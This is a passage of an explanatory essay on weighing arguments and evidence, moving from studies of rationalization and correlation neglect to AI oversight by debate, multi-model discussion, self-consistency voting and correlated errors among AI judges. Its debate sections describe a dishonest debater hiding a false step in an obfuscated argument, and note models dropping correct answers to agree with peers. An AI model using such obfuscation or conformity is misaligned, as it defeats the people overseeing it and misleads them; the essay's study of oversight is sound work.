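The number and variety of a person's reasons are very weak evidence of whether the person is rationalizing. Someone who studied a question carefully before deciding will have many reasons, and so will someone who decided first and has often had to defend the decision. Suppose 60% of rationalizers and 50% of honest reasoners would give at least four reasons. Hearing at least four then raises the probability that the speaker is rationalizing only from 50% to 55%. Among people who have thought hard about a subject, honest reasoners could easily be more likely than rationalizers to give that many.

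It is more informative when someone keeps a conclusion after every stated reason has been refuted, but listeners often apply this test badly. Suppose someone starts at even odds and has three independent reasons, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, plus an unspoken one with a ratio of 9, such as long experience of similar cases. Together, these reasons make the person 99.6% confident. If an opponent refutes all three stated reasons, the person should still be 90% confident, so we can't conclude anything from their refusal to give in. But they should admit to being less sure. A person whose confidence doesn't fall at all was probably not relying on those reasons. In the dumbfounding study, the figures of 20% and 32% measure only how many people found the behavior acceptable, not whether the others became less confident.

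People may also replace a reason as soon as someone refutes it. But an honest person with several reasons will do the same, so it helps to know whether they had the replacement before the challenge. A listener can ask for all the important reasons at the start. If new ones keep appearing, the speaker is probably searching for them during the argument, and we should treat them like the results of any other one-sided search.

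Sometimes people change their standards to fit the conclusion. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, had people judge men and women for jobs such as chief of police. Participants judged the applicants' qualifications accurately but decided that the job required whichever ones the applicant of the preferred sex had. A single participant's explanation would have looked reasonable, and the bias became visible only when the researchers gave the same qualifications to an applicant of the other sex. When participants had to commit to their criteria before they learned the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared. Asking for criteria in advance is a stronger test than questioning people afterwards, because the criteria can then support a conclusion the person doesn't want.

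### The borrowed kettle

A conclusion can be right even when the reasons given for it contradict each other. Sigmund Freud told a joke about a man accused of returning his neighbor's kettle with a hole in it. The man answers that he returned it undamaged, that it already had a hole when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it at all. Freud remarked in *The Interpretation of Dreams* that if even one of these defenses holds, the man must go free.

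He was right about the logic. Suppose a judge who has heard nothing from the man assigns the three possibilities probabilities of 20%, 15% and 5%. At most one of them can be true, so they add up to a 40% chance that the man is innocent. A lawyer who didn't know what had happened could reasonably raise all three.

But the man knows whether he borrowed the kettle. If he were innocent, he would probably give only the true defense. If an innocent man would assert all three 1% of the time and a guilty man 5% of the time, hearing them lowers the probability of his innocence from 40% to 12%. Contradictory reasons are therefore strong evidence of rationalization when the same person asserts all of them and is in a position to know better.

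Real disputes seldom meet both conditions. Lewandowsky, Cook and Lloyd (2018), in *The "Alice in Wonderland" Mechanics of the Rejection of (Climate) Science*, observed that opponents of climate policy say that the planet is cooling, that its warming is natural, and that warming is good for us. They argue that these claims have little in common except that each is a reason not to cut emissions. This pattern is good evidence of how a movement chooses its arguments. But different people may be making these claims, and any large political movement includes people who disagree. One person can also consistently say that the planet probably isn't warming, and that if it is, the cause is natural.

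Psychologists have also looked for contradictions in what individuals believe. In *Dead and Alive*, Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) asked 137 students about the death of Princess Diana. The more strongly students believed that she had been murdered, the more they tended to believe that she had faked her death. In a second study of 102 students, those who believed more strongly that Osama bin Laden was already dead before the American raid also tended to believe more strongly that he was still alive. The researchers suggested that people's underlying belief was that the authorities were hiding something, and that this made any theory consistent with it seem more plausible.

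A correlation like this can appear even if nobody believes both theories. Suppose 100 people rate two theories, that Diana was murdered and that she faked her death, from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Eighty accept the official account and give both theories a 1. Ten give murder a 6 and the faked death a 2, and the other ten do the reverse. The correlation between the two ratings is +0.29 because eighty people reject both theories, even though the other twenty each favor one and reject the other.

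Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023) showed in *Just Dead, Not Alive* that this happens in practice. They asked 7,641 people about 28 sets of contradictory theories and found the positive correlations again, but mostly because of people who believed the official accounts. Among those who didn't, the correlation was inconsistent and slightly negative overall. Some people may still believe contradictory theories, but the original correlations were not good evidence that many do.

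### When the conclusion comes first and is true

Even clear proof that someone is rationalizing is not direct evidence against their conclusion, because a reliable process may have produced it. An experienced doctor, for example, may sense that a patient is seriously ill before she can say why. Suppose she has this feeling about 80% of seriously ill patients and 20% of the others. Her feeling then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability of serious illness from 50% to 80%, even if every reason she gives for it is wrong.

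A clinician who feels 80% sure that a patient is ill may then count the same evidence twice. Suppose she notices that the patient is pale, tired and slow to answer. To someone with no prior opinion, each of these signs might have a likelihood ratio of 2, and multiplying her initial odds by all three ratios would give a probability of 97%. But if she would have found three such signs in any patient she already thought was ill, they add nothing, and the probability is still 80%. A blood test whose result doesn't depend on her opinion can add evidence, and a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 9 would justify raising the probability to 97%.

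Reasons that someone finds afterwards can still be sound, and other people can check them without knowing how the conclusion arose. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with thousands of results, mostly without proofs, and credited a goddess with showing him formulas in dreams. Mathematicians spent much of the next century looking for proofs. They usually knew in advance what they wanted to prove, but their proofs were no less valid for that. Ramanujan was equally confident of some claims about prime numbers that turned out to be false.

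## How listeners weigh several arguments, and what debate changes

Someone who hears several arguments has to judge how much they overlap and why the speaker chose them. In experiments, people often handle the overlap badly but are somewhat better at allowing for the speaker's motives, at least when those are obvious.

### Counting the same information twice

Economists call the mistake of treating overlapping reports as independent *correlation neglect*. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for it by having people guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an unbiased but noisy estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with one of the others. This group knew how the averages worked, so they could recover each missing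 estimate by doubling the average and subtracting A's number.

In one round, the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those gives about 9.9, because A's estimate of 12 gets 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. In the 2013 version of the paper, Enke and Zimmermann reported median guesses of 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second.

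Enke and Zimmermann put each person on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. According to their appendix to the published version, the median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the averages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the separate estimates. Tripling the maximum payment from 10 to 30 euros barely changed this. People also didn't improve over ten rounds, although they received no feedback. In another experiment, 288 people traded assets whose value they had to estimate in the same way, and they learned the true value after each round. Prices were still too high when A's estimate was high and too low when it was low.

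Correlation neglect makes people's guesses swing too far toward whichever source the others have consulted. It doesn't make the guesses too high or too low on average, since A's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. In a simpler version of the task, the median person did not make this error. Enke and Zimmermann concluded that most participants could do the arithmetic but approached the problem the wrong way, and that drawing their attention to the overlap helped a great deal. A listener who asks where each speaker got the information may therefore avoid much of the error.

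### Four articles and one expert

News reports often overlap because they quote the same person. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 people read invented articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. Some read one article on each side. Others read one pessimistic article and four optimistic ones, which either each cited a different expert or all cited the same one.

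Compared with people who read one article on each side, those who read articles citing four experts were 15 points more confident in the improvement on a 100-point scale, and those who read four articles citing the same expert were 13 points more confident. Most of the second group could pick out the expert's name afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked the repetition. The increases were similar, at 12 and 11 points, when students with no expertise had supposedly written the texts.

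These readers may have been reasoning sensibly. They may have assumed that four economists would rely on much the same statistics, like the friends who heard the same weather forecast, and so would be weaker evidence than four with separate data. But four economists should still count for more than one, since any one of them might have misread the statistics. Readers may also have thought that four journalists would choose the same expert only if she was unusually good, though that is harder to believe of four students.

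Yousif and colleagues also asked people directly whether they would find four articles more believable if each cited a different source. Half said they would, a third saw no difference, and the rest preferred a single source. Among those who preferred different sources, four experts raised confidence by 20 points and one repeated expert raised it by 14. This difference was not significant, but the comparison included only about 80 people, so it can't show that the effects were equal.

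The illusion mostly disappeared when the articles were about a bear at a school. Four students who each said they had seen it raised confidence by 23 points, while four articles quoting one student raised it by 4. Eyewitnesses don't normally need to rely on the same data, so the difference between four sources and one is much easier to see.

More repetition also weakens the illusion. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten social media posts in favor of genetically modified crops. The posts cited either a new expert each time or the same one. The first four favorable posts raised confidence about equally in both groups. Over the next six, confidence kept rising for people who saw new experts but leveled off for those who saw the same one. A second experiment with posts against the crops had a similar result.

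People also differ in how much they value separate sources. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 Americans each judged 60 real claims after seeing posts from people who agreed or disagreed. Almost everyone moved toward a consensus. Most didn't care whether its members had used separate sources, but some found separate sources more convincing. Correlation neglect is therefore common but not universal. It is an error whenever the listener knows that the reports share a source and has no other reason to trust them more.

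### When a weak argument backfires

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and let evidence for a conclusion reduce their confidence in it. The psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman studied this *weak evidence effect* in experiments (Brown University, 2011). Participants estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who first read about a bill offering a $250 tax credit for such cars gave lower estimates than those who didn't, although other people who judged the credit by itself thought it would help.

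The effect also appeared when money was at stake. Participants chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $30 if a prediction came true, so the bet was worth more on average if they thought the prediction had more than a one in three chance. People were less likely to bet that the Republicans would win the House of Representatives in 2010 if they had read that one of the party's candidates in a close race had received an endorsement. They were also less likely to bet that milk would spoil if they had read that its refrigerator had lost power for half an hour.

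Fernbach and his coauthors think that people focus on the cause they have just read about and forget the others. Suppose cheaper batteries and other developments give electric cars a 30% chance of reaching the target, and the tax credit alone would give them a 10% chance. If these are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 37%. Someone who thinks only about the credit will say 10%, which is lower than the 30% they might have said without hearing of it.

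That would be an error, but listeners can also have a good reason to lower their estimates, because a speaker who offers only a weak argument may have no better one, as with faint praise. *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the abstract in which the psychologists report that their second experiment ruled out this explanation. Several readers of the post were not persuaded. One pointed out that a credit of only $250 suggests that Congress has little enthusiasm for electric cars, which is a reason to expect fewer of them. The refrigerator example is harder to explain this way, because a brief power cut isn't evidence of anyone's lack of enthusiasm.

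The contest with hidden sticks provides better evidence that expectations about the speaker matter. Barnett and colleagues asked participants, before they judged, which of five sticks they thought a contestant would show, and 67% expected the strongest one. When these people saw a stick that only weakly supported the contestant, their average belief in the contestant's claim fell to 35 on a scale where 50 is neutral, while the average for everyone else was 50. Participants' own answers determined the groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if people draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out.

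The same evidence can also count for or against a conclusion depending on what listeners believe caused it. In 1962 the car rental company Avis advertised that it was "No. 2" and that this made it try harder. Being second is usually a bad sign, but if the leading company got there through advertising, its popularity is weaker evidence of its quality. Bhui and Gershman, in *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages* (2020), call this *explaining away*, and distinguish it from faint praise because it doesn't depend on what the speaker has omitted.

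They tested the idea with an invented car rental market and analyzed answers from 1,711 people. In one version, richer companies could advertise more. In the other, both companies advertised about equally, so advertising couldn't explain the leader's popularity. The share of people who became more likely to choose the second-place company because of a similar slogan was 10 percentage points lower when advertising was about equal. If people had simply liked underdogs, the amount of advertising shouldn't have mattered, so they were responding to a relevant fact about the market.

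This suggests a way to tell an error from a sensible inference. If an argument backfires because listeners think the speaker is hiding something, it should stop backfiring when they learn that the choice of argument was random. If it backfires because they have forgotten other causes, reminding them of those causes should help, but explaining how the argument was chosen should not.

### Too many good reasons

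Too many arguments, even strong ones, can make listeners suspicious of the speaker. Marginal Revolution's *Make three claims when trying to persuade* (2014) quotes the abstract of a paper by the marketing researchers Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson. They found that more claims made a better impression up to three, but a fourth made consumers skeptical of all the claims. The fourth claim had this effect when consumers knew that the source wanted to persuade them. According to CBIA's *In Marketing Three's a Charm*, it doesn't have this effect when they think the source has no such motive.

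That difference makes sense, because a motivated speaker is more likely to have searched for arguments and hidden the failures. But confidence doesn't have to start falling after three arguments. In the earlier example where an advocate might have examined either ten or forty possible arguments, it began to fall at the fifth, and other assumptions would move this point. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) found the three-claims effect again, but only among consumers who didn't form mental images of what the advertisement described.

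Other experiments found that extra arguments did little either way. In *15 reasons you should read this article!*, Catapano describes three that she ran with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala. In one, 369 people saw a social media post that gave either three or nine reasons to like a brand of iced coffee. Readers thought the person who gave nine reasons was more expert, but also more biased. They liked the coffee slightly more after nine reasons, but were no more interested in trying it. In another experiment, ten favorable reviews of a restaurant by the same person were no more persuasive than one.

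Catapano argues that the impressions of expertise and bias canceled each other out. This is plausible, but the experiments varied only the number of arguments, so they don't show that these impressions caused the result. A third experiment suggests that readers compare the number of arguments with what is normal. Most expected a reviewer to post only one review of a restaurant, and on average they thought 3.3 would be too many. Four arguments in a newspaper editorial would hardly surprise a reader. Catapano also cites an older study of imaginary trials, in which jurors became more convinced of guilt as the prosecution's arguments increased from one to four to seven.

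People can be suspicious of unanimous experts as well. In *Stronger evidence isn't always better* (2018), Perfors, Navarro and Shafto asked 566 people to imagine being journalists who could quote up to three people. They chose from five, ten or fifteen people, all but one of whom agreed. Most included the dissenter, and did so just as often with fifteen people to choose from as with five. Another 571 people read articles that quoted two or three people. They were much more likely to call the journalist biased if nobody in the article disagreed.

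This suspicion can easily go too far. A journalist who chose three people at random from fifteen would miss the only dissenter 80% of the time, so we should expect an article without dissent when experts nearly all agree. Still, most people who had a dissenter available did quote one, so readers could reasonably conclude that a journalist who left the dissenter out was less interested in balance, but not that the experts were divided. Quoting the dissenter also understates the experts' confidence. The fifteen experts' average confidence in the claim was 87%, but three quotations that included the dissenter averaged only 63%.

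### What an opponent adds

Enke (2017), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found that some people corrected fully for evidence that a selective source had kept from them, while many ignored it completely. The second group needs someone else to supply the missing evidence, so an opponent can be more useful to them than advice to be skeptical.

In the earlier example, an advocate examined ten possible arguments and presented the three that looked good. A listener who forgot the other seven ended up 77% confident, when 57% was correct. An opponent who knows about the seven failures will report them, and the listener can then take what both sides say at face value and still reach 57%.

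Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when competition has this effect in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, interested parties can withhold facts but can't lie. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what the parties want may not need competition, because they can infer from a single party's silence that the withheld facts are unfavorable to it. A less sophisticated decision-maker can still choose as well as they would with full information if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. This requires that, whenever the decision-maker is about to choose wrongly, some party prefers the right decision and can prove the facts that support it.

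Two opposing speakers may still leave out an argument that counts against them both. Two furnace salesmen will expose the faults in each other's furnaces, but neither may mention that the customer would save more by insulating the attic, because both want the customer to buy a furnace.

An opponent's silence can also be evidence. Suppose half of the arguments that sound convincing to a judge are flawed, and a capable opponent would expose 90% of the flaws. If the opponent finds nothing wrong with an argument, the probability that it is sound rises from 50% to 91%. With an opponent who would expose only 20% of the flaws, it rises to just 56%. The judge therefore needs to know how good the opponent is and whether there was time to reply. (This also assumes that the opponent can't persuade the judge that a sound argument is flawed.)

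### Debate as a way to supervise AI

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI systems by having them debate each other. People may soon need to judge answers from systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems defend different answers in a series of short statements, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the systems to win. Irving and his coauthors hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

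In one example, two systems debate where a person should go on vacation. One recommends Alaska, and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate has narrowed the question to a fact the person can check, so they don't have to compare every possible destination.

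Debate can save a judge much of the work of checking a claim. Suppose a system claims to know the total of a million numbers, too many for the judge to add. The judge asks it for the total of each half. If the two add up to the claimed total but that total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. The opponent chooses a half to dispute, and the first system divides that half again. After twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

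Irving and his coauthors made the comparison precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Their judge is limited to *polynomial time*, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With one untrusted adviser, such a judge can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof that is easy to check. With two ideal debaters, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. PSPACE includes problems about who wins a long game, where the possible lines of play multiply with each move. A debate needs to follow only one of those lines, provided that both debaters know the best moves.

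They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two systems that could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, with one of them arguing for a wrong digit, the judge was right 88.9% of the time.

Language models later made it possible to hold debates in words. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue about stories that the judge could read only through quotations the debaters supplied. Human judges choosing between two answers were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges were more accurate with debate than with *consultancy*, in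 which one model defends an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. They were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using language models as judges. Debate again beat consultancy on every task. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. On other tasks, such as mathematics, the results were mixed.

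Consultancy is a harsh test of a single adviser because it makes the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. Few people would hire such an adviser, so Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend. Judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

Judges in these studies had little personal interest in the answers. Salman Rahman and colleagues studied more divisive subjects in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people with different prior beliefs judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate made their judgments 4% to 10% more accurate than consultancy did. It helped people with mainstream beliefs most, but skeptical judges also improved, so an opponent can help even when the judge starts out on the wrong side.

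### Discussion is not the same as debate

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a method in which several AI models answer a question, read each other's answers, and then revise their own. The models don't have to defend a side, and there is usually no separate judge. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the final one. Yilun Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that this method improved models' answers to mathematical and factual questions.

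The improvement could come from the discussion or just from the vote. Suppose five models each answer questions with two possible answers, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote taken before any discussion would be right 68% of the time. To find out what discussion adds, we have to compare the accuracy after discussion with this 68% rather than with the 60% for a single model.

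Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li made this comparison on seven sets of test questions in *Debate or Vote* (2025). Voting alone accounted for most of the gains that other researchers had credited to discussion. The paper explains this mathematically by treating each model's belief in the correct answer as a *martingale*, which means that its expected value after the next round of discussion is the same as its value now. Under this assumption, discussion raises the belief in some models and lowers it in others, and on average these changes cancel.

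Discussion could even cancel the accuracy gained by voting. Suppose each of the five models repeatedly adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group until all five agree. Each original answer is equally likely to be the one that spreads, so the unanimous answer is right only 60% of the time. If the models had all switched to the answer most of them gave at first, they would have been right 68% of the time, the same as with a vote.

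Discussion does better only if correct answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. Choi and his coauthors improved the results by changing the method so that models were more likely to revise toward correct answers. Without such a change, discussion can make groups less accurate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Andrea Wynn, Harsh Satija and Gillian Hadfield found that this sometimes happened even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models often gave up correct answers to agree with the others instead of challenging mistakes.

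One advantage of debate over discussion is that an assigned opponent can't simply agree. The final count of answers in a discussion can also mislead anyone who doesn't know how the models reached it. If five models give the same answer after a discussion, four may have copied it from the fifth, whereas answers given beforehand are separate attempts.

### What debate cannot repair

Debate is unlikely to expose a mistake that both debaters and the judge make. Suppose 50% of convincing arguments are sound, 40% have a flaw that the opponent could notice, and 10% rest on a false belief that both debaters and the judge share. If the opponent exposes 90% of the ordinary flaws and none of the shared ones, an argument that survives is 78% likely to be sound. Exposing every ordinary flaw would raise that probability only to 83%. Two AI models that learned from similar text may well share false beliefs,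 and two copies of one model are even more likely to.

Debate also works badly when arguments take less time to make than to answer. Suppose a weak argument takes ten seconds to state and two minutes to refute. If each side has ten minutes, a speaker can make sixty arguments and the opponent can answer only five. A judge who treats the other fifty-five as conceded is making a mistake, because the opponent didn't have time to answer most of the arguments, whether or not they were good.

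The judge could limit each side to its three best arguments, or choose five of the sixty at random for the opponent to answer. If half of the sixty were sound, the chance that all five were flawed would be less than 3%. Choosing at random is better than letting the opponent choose, because the opponent could find five bad arguments in any long enough list.

A single long argument can cause the same trouble. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater presents an argument with many steps, at least one of which is false, but neither side knows which. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to say where the argument fails. In the example of the million numbers, the opponent would know that the total is wrong but not which half to dispute. An opponent who has to pick one step out of a thousand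 at random will probably pick a true one and lose the debate.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false step. The prover must then choose a probability to challenge and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If the prover can't locate the hidden error either, it can't identify which probability to challenge, so the obfuscation no longer gives it an advantage.

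Brown-Cohen and his coauthors prove that an honest debater can win this game without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof requires the argument to be *stable*, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. An argument of a thousand steps that all have to hold can be unstable. Few estimators could tell whether a single step is 99.9% or 99.99% probable given the ones before it, but across all thousand steps that difference changes the probability that they all hold from 37% to 90%.

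## When several AI answers agree

Many people check an AI model's answer by asking the question again or asking a different model, and they trust the answer more if it comes back the same. How much more they should trust it depends on how often the same answer would come back if it were wrong.

### Asking one model many times

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The wording is partly random, so one model can reason differently each time and reach different answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled 40 responses to the same question, and kept the most common final answer, whatever reasoning had led to it.

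PaLM, an older Google model, was asked how far apart two stops were on a 60-mile bike trip, with the first stop after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. It first answered 40 miles because it left out the last 15. Two more samples, worded differently, both gave the correct answer of 25. On a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the most common of several sampled answers raised PaLM's accuracy to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single answer.

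The method assumes that correct reasoning tends to arrive at the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. Suppose a model gets a question right in 40% of samples. If six wrong answers each come up 10% of the time, the right answer will almost certainly win a vote of 40 samples. If instead one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time and another 10%, the vote will be right only about a quarter of the time, which is worse than a single sample.

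Wang and colleagues also noticed that the model was more accurate on questions where more of its samples agreed. They suggested using agreement to estimate how uncertain the model is. Many developers have since treated agreement as a confidence score.

### Mistakes that coincide

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests whether written reasoning makes a model's wrong answers vary less. Althoubi used Qwen3, a family of open models whose users can switch reasoning on or off. Both modes run on the same trained network, which avoids the many other differences there would be between two separate models. Althoubi gave two sizes of Qwen3 five sets of test questions and sampled every question eight times in each mode. Including answers from four other models, the study collected 74,944 answers.

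Althoubi's *collision index* is the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question are identical. If *n* samples are wrong, and *n*ₐ of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the index is

C = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose the right answer is 12, and eight samples give 12 three times, 15 three times, 20 once and 31 once. Five samples are wrong, so the index is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. It would be 1 if all five had said 15 and 0 if they had all differed.

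Switching reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the larger model's index rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The model gets different questions wrong in each mode, which could distort the averages, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on questions the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The index rose in all nine comparisons with enough such questions. Several of the differences could be chance, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any single figure. All the comparisons used models from one family.

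Agreement is less informative when the index, C, is higher. If each sample has an even chance of being right and two samples agree, the odds that they are right are 1 to C. The shared answer is 77% likely to be right when the index is 0.30, and 67% when it is 0.49.

But the index can rise even when reasoning creates no new shared mistakes. Suppose that in the example above, reasoning corrects the two isolated errors, 20 and 31, and leaves the three 15s unchanged. All the remaining wrong answers are now identical, so the index rises from 0.3 to 1. Yet the vote, which was tied at three each, now favors the right answer by five to three.

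Something like this seems to have happened with Qwen3. The distribution of mistakes matters only if the model gets a question wrong fairly often, because when most samples are right, the right answer wins the vote anyway. Fewer than half the samples were right on 36.9% of questions without reasoning and on 13.6% with it, so the set of questions that voting could decide shrank by a factor of 2.7. These figures overcount such questions, since on some of them no sample was right and voting couldn't have helped. The two effects roughly canceled. Across all the models Althoubi tested, voting among eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500, with or without reasoning.

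### When every sample is wrong

Resampling can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a *self-consistent error*, and counted a wrong answer as one if fifteen more samples all had the same meaning as it. They compared models ranging in size from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as small ones, or slightly more. If that trend continues, a growing share of the remaining mistakes will look like confident answers.

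Tan and colleagues then tested a method that detects errors by measuring how much the samples differ in meaning. For one Llama model's answers to science questions, it ranked a right answer above a varying error 88% of the time, but above a self-consistent error only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. This failure was almost inevitable, because they had selected the self-consistent errors for not varying. Methods that don't compare samples also did worse, which is more worrying. On the same test, a classifier trained on the model's internal activity fell from 92% for varying errors to 79% for self-consistent ones.

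Comparing answers with those of a second model would expose many self-consistent errors. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B made them, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

Samples can also agree for reasons unrelated to the question. Althoubi cites Kaihua Ding's audit of multiple-choice tests, in which the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% when the options appeared in a different order. Some of the agreement had come from a preference for certain positions, like that of the shoppers who favored the stockings on the right.

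### Nine judges from seven companies

Different models may not have the same quirks, so developers often use a panel of them to judge other models' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested a panel of nine, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human readers counted as correct.

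The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

Unanimity was still informative. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, while the majority was right on 63.1% of the items where at least one judge disagreed. A unanimous vote was about four times as likely when the majority was right as when it was wrong. But nine independent judges of this quality would, on average, agree on a wrong answer less than once in 1,000 items, and these nine did so 29 times.

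Some of those 29 may not be real mistakes, because human readers often disagreed about the sentences too. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap, because the effective number rose only to 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the readers agreed.

The obvious remedies didn't work. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number to 1.93, partly because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, which fits what Althoubi found within a single model. Giving better judges more weight, or estimating each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of equally accurate independent judges.

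### Two models and a false claim

With only two models, a short formula shows how much shared error to expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define *false agreement* as the share of false claims that both models accept. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

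The first term is the rate at which both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is how much correlation between their errors adds to that rate. The table applies the formula to invented pairs of models.

| First model's error rate | Second model's error rate | Correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
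| 20% | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| 15% | 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Lowering the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26 helps a little, but most of the benefit disappears if the less similar model is also five points less accurate. Making both models five points more accurate helps more than lowering the correlation does.

Gorbett and colleagues found similar results with real models. They tested 15 open models from five families using *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's judgment of a claim from its internal activity rather than its text. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

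Two of the families contained only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs. They were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse. Without them, false agreement on the second type of probe was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs, and on the first type mixing families still gained only about one point. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models. But the comparison of families used probes, and the results might differ for written answers.

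### Catching shared errors without an answer key

Using the formula requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that works without this knowledge. They give both models two claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both has accepted a false claim, so if both models do this, they share an error.

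Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check proves that false agreement is at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so someone without an answer key couldn't tell them from correct ones.

The check therefore gives a minimum for the amount of false agreement and can never rule out more. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that it caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in written answers, depending on the dataset. On three of their four sets of paired claims, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% of them false. It is also least useful for the models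 people most want to rely on, because a model that rarely contradicts itself can still be wrong.

### Choosing models that differ

The company that made a model is a crude guide to how the model behaves, and selecting for measured differences works somewhat better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well a file-compression program could compress their responses together. If two models structure their text in similar ways, the program can reuse patterns from one response in the other. The measure corrects for response length and the characters used. Tieman and Markou calculated it from open-ended chat responses unrelated to the tests, so it requires no answer key.

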